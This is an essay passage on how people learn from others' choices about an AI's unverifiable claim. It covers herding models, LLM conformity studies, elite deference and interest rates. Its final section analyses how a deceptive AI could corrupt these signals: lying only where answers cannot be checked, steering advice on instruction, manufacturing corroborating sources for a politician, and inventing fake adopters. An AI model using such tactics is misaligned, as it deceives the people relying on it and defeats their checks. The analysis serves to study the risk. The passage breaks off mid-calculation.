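Here c is the advantage of being careful when nobody else accepts unchecked answers, s is the strength of social proof, and θ is how consistently people choose the better option. If θ is 10, s is 0.6 and c is 0.3, the share of people who accept unchecked answers can settle at either 7% or 93%, depending on where it starts. Two otherwise identical towns with the same AI could therefore form opposite habits.

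This can happen only if θs is greater than 4. As in the snowball condition for the stock forecasts, ten extra points of visible use must produce more than ten points of new use at some level of use. In the forecasting experiment, ten extra points produced less than four. The comparison isn't exact, because participants in that experiment chose between the algorithm and their own forecasts and had no option to check.

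The full simulation, in which people differed from one another, never produced two stable outcomes, even with strong social proof. People reached the same outcome whether they started out trusting or doubting the AI. Checking declined smoothly as social proof got stronger, so Biswas expects any real decline to be gradual, which would make it harder to notice than a sudden collapse.

### What if the others are AI agents?

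Some of the choices people observe now come from AI agents, which are AI systems that act on someone's behalf. For example, the reader might see shares in the drug's manufacturer rising without knowing that AI agents are doing much of the buying. Those agents might copy each other too.

Hansen and Lee (2025) tested this in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, by repeating a 2009 experiment on herding. They replaced the original participants, 32 finance professionals in London, with four language models. In the game, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Traders act one at a time, and each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. They see the price and all earlier trades, then buy, sell or do nothing.

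In one version, the price responded fully to what each trade revealed, so traders did best to follow their own signals. The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In the other version, the price responded too little, so after a run of purchases the asset could still be cheap enough that even a trader with a bad signal should buy it. Here the models followed their own signals 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals, and never traded against their signals to follow other traders.

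That independence was partly a mistake, because joining the herd would have been the better choice in more than a third of the models' decisions in the second version. Their explanations show that they often ignored what other traders had done. In a round of the first version, for example, an agent with a bad signal bought the asset at 15.52 because it calculated the expected value as 30, which would have been correct if its signal had been the only evidence. But the low price reflected earlier sales and implied only about a 16% chance that the asset was worth 100. The bad signal should have lowered that to about 7%, so the agent should have sold.

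Hansen and Lee then ran the second version again and told the models when following the herd was the best choice. The models now herded in 47% of decisions, though herding was the best choice in 82%, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. The models tested, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, are old by the standards of late 2026.

Newer models do follow a crowd in a different kind of test, based on Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s. Asch had actors give an obviously wrong answer to see whether a participant would repeat it. In the AI version, researchers tell a model its peers' answers and see whether it changes its own. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found conformity in every leading model it tested. The effect was strong when the peers' answer was close to what the model would have said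 without them, and negligible when it was far away. Increasing the number of peers from five to ten often did not strengthen the effect.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often models that had answered a question correctly on their own switched to a wrong answer given by all their peers. Models switched more often when the peers had a stated credential. The studies reviewed in *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) also find that conformity varies with how reliable the peers are and how the agents are connected.

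These results don't contradict the trading experiment, because the tasks are so different. The trading models had an exact figure for their signal's reliability and could calculate a value from it, but to learn from other traders they had to infer what each trade implied. In the conformity tests, the model reads its peers' answer directly and may have no clear estimate of how reliable its own answer is. The models are also from different generations, so it's hard to tell how much of the contrast comes from the task.

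Following a majority can be sensible. A model that is right 85% of the time on yes-or-no questions should switch its answer if five independent peers, each right 70% of the time, all disagree with it. It probably shouldn't switch if the five are copies of one system. *LLMs Trust Their Own* measures only switches from right answers to wrong ones, so its conformity rate doesn't show how often listening to peers would have corrected a mistake.

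If the reader learned that a thousand AI agents had bought the drug for their owners, she would need to know what instructions the agents had. If each agent considered only its own evidence, and they didn't all have the same evidence, she could learn something about that evidence from every purchase. But the owners could have told their agents to buy whatever is popular, and the purchases would look the same to her.

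## Are powerful people better guides than the crowd?

If the reader learns little by counting the people who take the drug, she might learn more by watching a few well-chosen people. Ministers, investors and the heads of large companies can pay for advice that she can't afford, and some of them rose by being good at judging other people's claims.

In *Common sense as a prior*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) makes a general case for listening to such people. He advises asking what a wide range of trustworthy people would conclude if they had your evidence and were trying to get the answer right. He calls the way these people reason "elite common sense" and treats it as a starting point. Someone with unusual evidence may end up disagreeing with them, as long as seeing that evidence would probably bring them to the same view.

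Beckstead judges who is trustworthy by indicators that many people would accept, such as academic or business success, because people who impress you personally tend to resemble you and share your blind spots. As a rough guide, he suggests the top 10% of people with an Ivy League-standard education. He accepts that elites are often wrong, but thinks what matters is whether you are more reliable than they are. The reader in our example knows almost nothing about ageing, so she has little reason to think she is.

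Beckstead also gives somewhat more weight to what these people conclude than to the reasons they state, because people can be right without being able to explain why. In one of his examples, villagers in Java treated night-blind children by dripping juice from a roasted lamb's liver into their eyes. They then fed the children the rest of the liver, but didn't consider this part of the treatment. Liver is rich in vitamin A, so the remedy worked for a reason the villagers didn't know. An observer who dismissed the remedy because of their explanation would have been wrong.

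The villagers could see whether a child's sight improved, but people taking the ageing drug can't see any comparable result. Beckstead expects people to try harder to be accurate when being right benefits them now, but not necessarily when the rewards are far off. By his reasoning, elite opinion should count for less on a claim that takes twenty years to check.

### Why do people copy the prestigious?

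People in every society look up to successful individuals, and the reason may be evolutionary. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, argue that natural selection favoured people who could pick out the most successful members of their group and copy them. Spending time near a skilled hunter makes it easier to learn from him, so learners offer him respect and favours in return for access. A newcomer who can't judge hunting can then start by copying whoever receives the most respect. Henrich and Gil-White call this freely given respect prestige, and distinguish it from dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it.

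Copying prestigious people works only if prestige goes to people with real skill. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019) reviewed the evidence in *Prestige-biased social learning* and found it hard to tell whether this happens. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men reputed to be good hunters did better on three of four tests of skill, including archery. Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, one study found no significant link between prestige and knowledge of medicinal plants. The researchers asked villagers to list important men, and 72% of the nominations went to people with formal positions, so the study may have measured power more than prestige.

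In one experiment in the review, participants designed virtual arrowheads over three "hunting seasons" and could see how long other players had spent looking at each design. They tended to copy the designs that had received the most attention. In the third season they could also see each design's score, but they relied on attention about as much as on scores, even though attention was unrelated to success in this game.

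People can also gain attention because they already have it. The LessWrong essay *Dangers of deference* warns that the problems of deferring get worse when people choose whom to defer to based on how much others already defer to them. A crowd can settle on a leader the way it settles on a pill, by following the first few people who chose.

Prestigious people also influence others on subjects outside their own field. Henrich and Gil-White's explanation, as Jiménez and Mesoudi describe it, is that a learner can't easily tell which of a hunter's habits make him successful, so it is sensible to copy them all, even if that includes his tattoo or magic charm. Similarly, someone who admires the founder of a large company can't easily tell whether the founder's morning pill contributed to his success or had no more effect than the charm.

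### Voters who knew what the insurers wanted

The best-known evidence that following powerful groups can work comes from politics. In 1988, Californians voted on five complicated proposals about car insurance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103*, the insurance industry sponsored two of them and the state's trial lawyers backed another. The industry spent a state-record $60 million on its campaign.

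Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters on what they knew about the proposals and whether they knew the industry's position on each. Poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position voted almost exactly like well-informed ones, with support for each proposal differing by at most 3 percentage points. Poorly informed voters who didn't know the position differed from those who did by 7 to 47 points, depending on the proposal.

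These voters could use the insurers' positions as a guide without sharing their interests. A driver who wanted cheaper insurance could treat the industry's support for a proposal as a reason to vote against it. Someone whose aims conflict with the observer's can therefore be a useful guide, as long as the observer knows what those aims are. In the drug example, the reader might watch companies that sell annuities, which pay customers a fixed income until they die. Such a company loses money if its customers live longer than expected. If it began to charge more to people who took the drug, it would be risking sales because it believed the drug works.

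In his earlier dissertation, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (1991), Lupia found that this kind of learning requires enough credible groups to learn from. Without them, even rational voters can choose the option that is worst for them, and wealthy interests can manipulate the result.

Lupia's test of knowledge gave credit for wrong options that voters had left blank, so about half of those who guessed at random would have counted as well informed. When the same data are scored more strictly, the general pattern holds, but the gap between well-informed voters and poorly informed ones who knew the industry's position grows to between 3 and 8 points.

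Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins raise a more serious doubt in a later study, *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*. They asked 1,002 people leaving polling stations in San Diego in 2008 about Proposition 7, which would have made California's utilities generate half their energy from renewable sources by 2025. The electricity companies spent almost $30 million trying to defeat it. As in Lupia's study, voters who knew the companies' position voted much like those who knew basic facts about the proposal.

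But Burnett and colleagues had also asked voters whether they wanted more renewable energy even if it raised their bills. Neither knowing the companies' position nor knowing the facts made people more likely to vote in line with their answer. Overall, 26% voted against their stated preference. Some supporters of renewable energy may have had good reason to do so, since the proposal could have been badly designed. Still, Lupia showed only that the two groups voted alike, which doesn't mean they voted well.

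### Experts, elites and a broken lock

The insurers were powerful, but they were also experts on insurance. The economist Robin Hanson distinguishes the two roles in *Yet More Elites Vs Experts*. He says an elite's status comes from some mixture of wealth, intelligence, beauty, fame and achievement, as judged by other elites. The same person can play either role at different times.

Hanson compares experts and elites to the servants and masters of a rich household. Servants talked about practical matters, where they soon learned what worked, and could criticise each other bluntly. Masters talked in ways that displayed their own qualities and protected their alliances. He thinks elites today mostly behave like the masters, despite claiming to listen to experts. He allows that their style may be useful, since someone has to manage conflicts and set the household's goals. But skill at those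 tasks doesn't help anyone judge a factual claim, such as whether a pill slows ageing.

Elites can ask experts, but this can go wrong, as the computer scientist Wei Dai described in a comment on Beckstead's essay. The companies behind Blu-ray discs paid several million dollars for a copy-protection system, presumably after checking with independent consultants. Several film studios chose Blu-ray because of the system, and one analyst expected it to last ten years. A month after the first discs that used it went on sale, people could copy them with commercially available software.

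Dai suspected that most cryptographers privately thought such systems were hopeless. The consultants may have been unable to break this one themselves and too embarrassed to add that someone else probably could. He suggested that the executives should have asked whether these consultants would have told them about a fatal weakness if there had been one. That question is about how likely the consultants were to approve a weak system, which is the denominator of a likelihood ratio. If consultants approve 90% of sound systems and 80% of weak ones, their approval has a likelihood ratio of only 1.13, however distinguished they are.

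Beckstead replied that the executives had lacked access to some experts' opinions, but could still have consulted a broad group of trustworthy people. His method would then have given them a reasonable answer that happened to be wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, worried that this made the method too flexible. If either the experts or the broader group got a question wrong, a defender could say that the other was the right group to ask. He joked that one could first find the correct answer and then pick an elite that agreed with it.

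In response, Beckstead said that people should choose their indicators of trustworthiness in advance and stick to them. That is a good rule for the reader. Suppose she can think of ten groups that might count as elite, and each has a 20% chance of favouring a drug that doesn't work. If the groups decide independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one favours it, so she should decide whose choice matters before she finds out who takes the drug.

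But she can't tell from the rule which group to choose. Yudkowsky preferred to make a best guess about whom to trust on each question, and for Blu-ray he would have asked a well-known cryptographer. Beckstead agreed that elites should defer to cryptographers if they know what cryptographers think. They still disagreed about what to do when nobody can find out what the experts think. The reader is in that position too if the only people able to judge the drug are keeping quiet.

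### What might a minister know about the drug?

Powerful people might have better evidence than anyone else. A billionaire could pay a laboratory to test the drug privately, or a minister could see a confidential safety report. Choices based on such evidence would be well worth copying. But most powerful people who take the drug may have no such evidence, and the reader usually can't tell which ones do.

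Suppose one powerful person in five has paid for a private assessment that is right 90% of the time, and follows it. The other four take the drug for status, at the same rates as earlier, 80% of the time if it works and 70% if it doesn't. The whole group then takes it 82% of the time if it works and 58% if it doesn't, a ratio of 1.41. Seeing one of them take it raises the reader's belief that it works from 50% to 59%. If she knew which of them had paid for the assessment, seeing that person take it would raise her belief to 90%.

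A refusal from someone in this group would lower her belief from 50% to 30%, as much as an unfavourable impression of her own would. The people who take the drug for status seldom refuse it, so a refusal is more likely to come from someone who has seen an assessment.

Wealth also makes it easier to hedge. A rich man can have his blood tested every week and stop taking the pill at the first sign of damage, so he risks less than the reader and needs less confidence to try it. An investor can buy shares in the drug's maker and in its main competitor. Anyone who sees only the first purchase will overestimate his confidence in the drug.

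Powerful people may also gain from being seen to take the drug. A minister might want to look modern or help a national industry. *Dangers of deference* points out that people who defer to someone's behaviour tend to adopt whatever belief would explain it. If the minister takes the drug for publicity, his admirers may adopt a belief that he never held.

Asking for his reasons may not settle the matter, because people often hide that they are deferring. *The problem of graceful deference*, a later essay by the same author, gives an example from research on the dangers of AI. The author worked on decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally) mainly because Yudkowsky did, but when asked about it would give a long argument for the subject's importance. When many people do this, outsiders think a whole field has reached a view independently. The author wishes people would say whom they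 are following, so that others could examine that person's view.

Wei Dai objected that people who planned to spend their careers on the problem could have become experts on its strategic questions instead of deferring. The author answered that nobody can become an expert on most of the questions that matter to them. A minister certainly can't, and he may be taking the drug because his doctor takes it.

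### Why it is safer to be wrong together

People in powerful positions have a further reason to copy each other, because others are always judging their competence. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed how this can lead managers to copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial evidence of their own. The copying is bad for society but rational for managers who care about their reputations.

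In their model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest. Each is either a good or a poor judge of investments, and nobody, including the managers, knows which. The important assumption is that good judges tend to have the same impression because they are picking up on something real, while poor judges' impressions are noise. Two managers who agree are therefore more likely to be good judges.

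Some figures make the mechanism clearer. Suppose half of all managers are good judges. A good judge's impression is right 80% of the time, and any two good judges always have the same impression. A poor judge's impression is right half the time. If employers assume that both managers follow their own impressions, then once they know how the investment turned out, they will estimate the probability that the second manager is a good judge as follows:

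| | First manager was right | First manager was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Second manager agreed | 65% | 46% |
| Second manager disagreed | 13% | 53% |

Being wrong alone badly damages the second manager's reputation, but being wrong along with the first manager does little harm. Suppose the second manager's impression differs from the first manager's choice. Their impressions are equally reliable, so the first manager is as likely to be right as wrong. The second manager's rating then averages about 56% if he agrees and 33% if he disagrees. Even if he had extra evidence that nobody else could see, he would have to be about 88% sure that the first manager was wrong before disagreeing gave him the higher average rating.

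Employers may realise that the second manager is copying the first. If so, they learn nothing from his agreement, and his rating stays at 50%. He still has no reason to stop, because if he disagreed, they would infer that his impression differed from the first manager's, and his rating would fall to 33% on average.

The problem is worse when results take a long time. If two chief executives are deciding whether their companies' health plans should cover the ageing drug, people can judge them for the first twenty years only by whether they agreed. On the same figures, observers who expect them to follow their own impressions will rate the second at 60% if he agrees with the first and 33% if he doesn't, whichever of them is right. The consultants in the regret experiment minded failure less when their colleagues had used the same tool, and they were only imagining their jobs, while executives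 have real jobs to lose.

This mechanism depends on good judges making the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, having made the same mistake as others would be a much weaker excuse. It also has less effect on a founder who owns the company and has nobody to impress, so his decision may be better evidence than a hired manager's, given the same information.

### Do interest rates show what investors believe about AI?

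People already look at powerful investors' choices to infer what they believe about AI. The claims in these cases, such as how soon AI will transform the economy, are made by people, unlike the drug claim, which came from an AI that knows more than its audience. But they can also take decades to check, and an onlooker has the same trouble interpreting what others do about them.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking at interest rates, first in an online post and then in the paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They argue that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer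 higher interest rates to attract lenders.

A standard formula in economics expresses this as

r = ρ + δ + γg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly probability that everyone dies, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and δ is zero, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 11% gives a rate of 12%. If everyone expected growth to jump from 2% to 11% in twenty years, a thirty-year loan would combine twenty years at 3% with ten years at 12%, for an average of 6%. So the loan's rate should double long before the technology arrives.

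Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) notes that an attraction of the method is that it applies even to assets with no direct connection to AI. US government bonds are one example, and people don't buy them to look modern.

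*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that growth is not a single thing. The formula treats growth as more of what people already have. But if AI brought things that money can't yet buy, people might save more to afford them. Someone who expected a treatment in 2046 that added thirty healthy years to her life would have a good reason to save now.

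The economist Caleb Maresca challenges the argument more directly in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). He models an economy in which people differ from one another and AI can do most human work. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Many people can fear losing their incomes even when the economy is growing rapidly, and they will accept a very low return on a safe asset.

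His earlier work found an effect in the opposite direction. In Maresca (2025), households expect their wealth when AI arrives to determine their share of what it produces. They race to accumulate wealth beforehand, which could push interest rates up well before any breakthrough. Beliefs about AI would cause this rise, but through a different channel from the one Chow and colleagues describe.

These models make low interest rates much weaker evidence that investors do not expect transformative AI. Suppose the original argument is correct, and the chance of low rates is 80% if investors do not expect transformative AI and 10% if they do. Low rates are then eight times as likely if investors do not expect it. Now suppose there is an even chance that Maresca's 2026 model is right instead, and that under it the chance of low rates is 80% in both cases. The overall chance of low rates if investors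 do expect transformative AI rises to 45%, and the ratio drops from 8 to 1.8. A rise in rates would also be ambiguous, because governments and companies can push rates up by borrowing heavily, whatever lenders think about AI.

Interest rates can show at most what investors believe. The accuracy of those beliefs depends on how much investors know about AI, and most people who trade government bonds are not experts on it.

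### Is a huge investment a vote of confidence?

Spending on data centres looks like a more direct sign of belief. Companies are putting enormous sums into AI, and they would probably not do so if they expected it to fail. But when several of them invest, their decisions may not be separate informed judgements.

But some of these investments may depend on others. In circular financing, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. The AI company might never have placed its large order without the investment, but an onlooker may count the two as independent judgements.

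Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which orders $10 billion of chips. A cloud company sees the order, concludes that demand is strong and builds a data centre for the AI company to rent. A bank lends money for the building because the AI company has impressive backers. Four organisations have committed themselves, but all four commitments may rest on the chipmaker's original judgement. If the chipmaker was mainly trying to sell chips, it was less confident in the AI company than its investment suggested.

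Debt weakens the evidence further. Someone who invests borrowed money keeps the profits if the project succeeds but may share the losses with lenders if it fails, so they can sensibly go ahead with less confidence than if they were risking only their own money. Lenders should in principle check the project themselves, but that is hard when the financing is opaque.

Companies may also invest because they are afraid of being left behind. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI*, Maresca's post about his 2025 paper, quotes a podcast interview in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted that "there will be overbuild" of computing power because "everybody's going to race". An executive can therefore expect the industry to build too much and still choose to build. His investment shows that he thinks staying out would be worse for his company, not that he expects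 the spending to pay off.

The investors may still be right about AI, but circular financing means that an onlooker should count fewer independent judgements. A company that had no dealings with the others, and paid for AI tools out of its own profits after trying them for a year, might be better evidence than the entire chain.

### What AI leaders say and what they do

The heads of AI companies also make public statements about AI, which readers can easily mistake for choices. Suppose a reader wants to know whether it is wise to trust AI with important decisions, and counts how many of these leaders say that humans should stay in charge. The leaders risk almost nothing by saying so, and it may make a rival who says otherwise look reckless. If each leader would say much the same thing whatever he privately believed, the statements have likelihood ratios close to 1.

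A company's statement about how it trains its AI is a little different, because it describes something the company does. Anthropic, for example, says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Training takes work, and outsiders can partly test the result by seeing how the model behaves. They would learn more from seeing which decisions each company lets its own AI make without a person's approval, especially decisions that could cost the company a lot of money. Much of that happens in private, and outsiders usually hear about it from the company.

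The leaders' choices would also reflect what they want. Whether people *should* hand important decisions to AI is partly a question of values, and someone who runs an AI company might be happy with an arrangement that the reader would hate. Leaders' choices about one kind of decision also wouldn't show whether they trust AI with others. An executive who commutes in a driverless car trusts AI to drive, but he might not trust it to choose his medicines.

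## How could an AI exploit or corrupt these signals?

The calculations so far assume that the AI's mistakes are unintentional. But an AI could mislead people deliberately, because its training went wrong or because whoever controls it told it to. It could then give the reader a false answer and tamper with the choices she is using to check that answer.

Another person's choice is most useful to her if that person has information, has something at stake, judges independently and wants what she wants. An AI could undermine all four conditions. She also assumes that the people she sees taking the drug are real, and an AI could fake them.

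### Accurate wherever anyone can check

An AI can be right 85% of the time and still be wrong on every question people can't check. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions, of which people can check 850. It answers those 850 correctly and gives false answers to the other 150. Its visible record is perfect, but anyone who knew the pattern would take its recommendation of the ageing drug, which people can't check, as proof that the drug doesn't work.

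The reader doesn't know whether she is dealing with a system like this. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI would recommend the drug whether or not it works, and a 90% chance that it is honest, in which case it is right 85% of the time. The AI would then recommend the drug with probability 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 = 86.5% if the drug works, and 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 = 23.5% if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio drops from 5.67 to 3.68, so the recommendation raises her belief from 50% to 79% rather than 85%. If the chance of dishonesty is 27%, the ratio is only 2.33, the same as for one person's impression. Above that level, people with unfavourable impressions should no longer follow the AI's recommendation. Even a perfect record on checkable questions would do little to lower her estimate of the chance of dishonesty.

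The same AI can also be accurate or misleading depending on its instructions. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment run from the University of Bayreuth. Participants first decided how much of a regular income to invest, then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index but charged different fees. For any given amount invested, one fund paid more whatever the index did, but it took some arithmetic to see which.

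Some participants could ask a chatbot for advice. It ran on GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model that picked the better fund 99% of the time when the researchers asked it neutrally. In the experiment, the researchers told it to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random, and let it find its own arguments. Other participants got advice from a person who would earn a commission if the participant chose a particular fund. Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund.

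| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Person without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% |

The chatbot raised the share of people who chose well by over 20 percentage points or cut it by almost 30, depending on its instructions. In both directions, it changed people's choices more than the human advisers did, though the gap was smaller for advisers who said they worked in finance.

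Telling participants that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no detectable difference. But they didn't know *which* fund would earn the bank its bonus, so they couldn't correct for its interest. Californian voters could correct for the insurance industry's interest once they knew which insurance proposals it supported.

The stakes were also low. Participants earned £4.46 on average, and someone who invested the maximum would have lost only about 2% of the fund's final value by choosing the worse fund. People may be harder to mislead about their savings or health.

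### Advising everyone the reader watches

An onlooker could have learned a lot from the investors who had no advice. If the same fund is best for everyone and each person independently has a 63.7% chance of choosing it, there is a more than 99% chance that most people in a group of a hundred will choose it. If all hundred instead consult a chatbot that promotes the worse fund, about a third will still choose well, but most will almost certainly choose the worse fund, and an onlooker who follows the majority will be wrong.

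Even when an AI gives everyone honest advice, a crowd that follows it adds no evidence beyond the AI's answer. A dishonest AI could do more damage by choosing whom to persuade. It might target the first two people to decide, or the scientists whose choices the reader trusts most. In the earlier example, these scientists took the drug 60% of the time if it worked and 20% if it didn't, a likelihood ratio of 3. If an AI persuades a third of them to take it whether or not it works, the figures become 73% and 47%, and the ratio falls to 1.57.

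The AI could also hide that these people share a source. In the experiment by Connor Desai and colleagues, people stopped gaining confidence from repeated posts when they could see that every post cited the same expert. An AI that talks to people separately could give each of them a different reason to take the drug. A scientist might hear about its effects in mice and an investor about its sales. Anyone who later compared their reasons would think they had reached the same conclusion independently.

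People can carry an AI's influence into conversations where the AI is no longer present. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people talked to a chatbot with opinions before discussing the same topic with other people. Participants whose chatbot consistently opposed their views trusted it less, yet they were more likely to change their initial opinions in the later discussion than those who had talked to other kinds of chatbot. Changing one's mind after hearing the other side can be reasonable, but the other people in the discussion might not know that a chatbot had contributed to the change.

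#### A politician with six sources

The LessWrong essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical worst case. An AI wants a busy politician to believe, falsely, that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The AI says so directly, and other sources seem to support the claim. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work. A think tank's report finds fault with the adviser's past advice, and constituents send angry emails about an issue that the adviser said to ignore. When the politician asks the AI for evidence against the claim, it offers only weak arguments. The politician ends up with six sources that support the AI, all of which trace back to it in some way.

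In the drug example, if the politician treats the AI's claim as worth 1.73 and each of the six sources as a separate impression worth 0.85, the total is 6.8, or a probability of 99.9%. An honest AI's claim alone would justify 85%, and a claim the AI would have made whether or not it was true would justify no change.

The essay's thought experiment deliberately assumes a pessimistic case in which AIs try hard to spread particular falsehoods and nobody has taken precautions. But the politician only has to believe one surprising claim from an adviser whose other surprising claims have turned out to be true, which requires less than mind control.

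A rival AI might expose the lie, but to be much help it would have to show where the six other sources got their information. If the politician trusts the rival as much as the first AI and it says the adviser is loyal, the two AIs' answers should cancel out. But a politician who still counts the six other sources separately would have a total of 5.1 left and would be 99.4% sure that the adviser is a traitor.

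According to the essay, people may not be able to rely on rival AIs for this. The second AI might cooperate with the first, or might never see the evidence. If the two did argue in front of the politician, he or she might dismiss the dispute as another AI mistake, or give up on working out who was right. People who stopped trusting AI altogether could lose to competitors who still used it.

The essay also argues that truth often fails to correct beliefs that people have reasons to keep, as when tobacco executives long maintained that smoking was safe. That history is less discouraging than the essay suggests, since the evidence about smoking eventually persuaded most people. But that evidence took decades to accumulate, and it would be twenty years before anyone could show believers in the ageing drug that it lacked the promised benefit.

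### What if one speaker never listens?

An AI that talks to millions of people doesn't have to influence each of them directly, because they also talk to each other. *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi, 2009) models how far a belief can spread if some members of a society influence others without listening much in return.

Everyone in the model starts with an estimate of some quantity, such as how many years the drug adds to life. The average of these estimates is the true value, so the society as a whole has all the information it needs. People then meet in pairs. When two ordinary people meet, both adopt the average of their estimates. If one thinks the drug adds two years and the other thinks six, they both leave thinking four.

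Some members are "forceful". When a forceful agent influences someone, that person's estimate moves at least half of the way towards the agent's, while the agent's estimate stays the same. For example, a person who starts at two years and gives 90% weight to the agent's estimate of six years ends up at 5.6. The forceful agent could be a newspaper, a political leader, or a stubborn person whom others mistake for an ordinary one.

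Without forceful agents, everyone eventually agrees on the truth. Forceful agents can make the agreed estimate wrong, though everyone still eventually agrees as long as even the forceful agents sometimes take in what others think. The estimate then depends partly on who happens to meet whom and in what order, and on average it gives some people's first estimates more weight than others'.

The damage depends on whom the forceful agent influences. One example in the paper has six people in two groups of three, with a single link between the groups. If the agent forcefully influences the person across that link, each person in the agent's group ends up with 1.25 times an equal share of the weight, and each person in the other group with 0.75 times. Suppose the first group thinks the drug adds six years and the second thinks it adds none. The right answer is three years, but on average they will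 settle on 3.75. If the agent forcefully influences only a member of its own group, the average outcome stays at three, because all the weight the agent gains comes from that member.

In the first case, the forceful agent's two companions gain as much weight as the agent does, because the three talk among themselves so much that the agent passes on roughly their shared view. An AI company's staff or its most active users could gain influence in the same way, without speaking to the people they influenced.

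Acemoglu and colleagues also proved that in a large, well-connected society, a fixed number of forceful agents who each influence only a fixed number of people have almost no effect on what everyone ends up believing. These agents hear from the rest of society and become more moderate before their own views can spread far. The result doesn't cover a popular chatbot, because the number of people it influences grows with the population. If its developers train new versions on what its users write, the training text may also come mostly from people it has already influenced, which is the situation where misinformation spreads furthest in the model.

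The model leaves out agents who know the truth and try to hide it, so it describes stubbornness better than deceit. Its agents also receive no new evidence, so if a single forceful agent never updated, everyone else would eventually adopt its estimate. People with access to a real drug's safety data might be less easily led.

### Making it pay to go first

Someone who risks money and health on the drug has a reason to find out whether it works. An AI could weaken that reason by giving people other benefits for taking it. Suppose a man would gain as much from a drug that works as he would lose from one that doesn't, and his own impression is right 70% of the time. If taking the drug also brings him a reward worth more than 40% of the possible loss, he should take it even if his impression is unfavourable, so his choice would give the reader no evidence about whether the drug works.

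An AI could reward early users of the drug without openly bribing them. If it helps people with their work, it could recommend early users to employers or give them more useful help. It could also advise them to buy shares in the drug's maker before they publicly take the drug. If enough people followed them, the shares would rise and the early users would make money even if the drug was useless. An onlooker might take their real success as a sign that they had been right about ageing.

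Small rewards may have little effect. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave symbolic awards to users of the discussion site Reddit. Each award came from either an apparent person or an obvious bot and carried one of four explanations. The study compared these eight kinds of award with no award, across 2,442 cases. None of the awards made people post more, and people who heard from a bot that they had won its award in a lottery posted less. The study tested only whether the awards made people more active, and a symbolic award from a stranger is a much weaker inducement than money or a better job.

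A more general objection is that people are hard to fool when a mistake would harm them. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than many suppose, because they weigh new claims against what they already believe and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. In his view, most attempts at mass persuasion fail, and many false beliefs have little effect on what people do. If he is right, an AI might get many people to say that the drug works but far fewer to take it, so watching what people do would still be a fairly good safeguard.

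The LessWrong essay addresses a similar objection, that people resist beliefs they have an incentive to reject. It replies that a very useful AI would give people incentives to believe it. If a politician dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill and the state then had to pay for emergency repairs, the politician would be slower to ignore the AI next time. The politician would trust the AI about the adviser because trusting it had helped on other matters, so the AI wouldn't need to make that particular lie attractive.

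Mercier's argument also applies poorly to the drug. People would probably notice if it made them ill, and would then have good reason to stop taking it. But if it is merely useless, they lose only the price of the pills and see nothing go wrong for twenty years, so they have little reason to be on guard.

An AI could even mislead the reader without misleading any of the people she watches. For example, it might recommend the drug only to 90-year-olds, for whom the risk is worth taking, and then show their choices to a 35-year-old woman.

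### Adopters who don't exist

An AI may find it easier to invent people than to persuade real ones. In the cascade model, everyone starts copying once one option leads by two choices. If Anna and Ben are fake accounts that report taking the drug, and Carla believes they are real, she will take it even if her own impression is unfavourable, and so will everyone after her. The two fake accounts have the same effect as two real people with favourable impressions.

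Carla should be harder to move if she knows that some accounts are fake. Suppose half of all the accounts she can see are fake and always report taking the drug. The other half belong to real people who follow their own impressions, so 70% of them take it if it works and 30% take it if it doesn't. A randomly chosen account then reports taking the drug with probability

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85% if it works, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65% if it doesn't.

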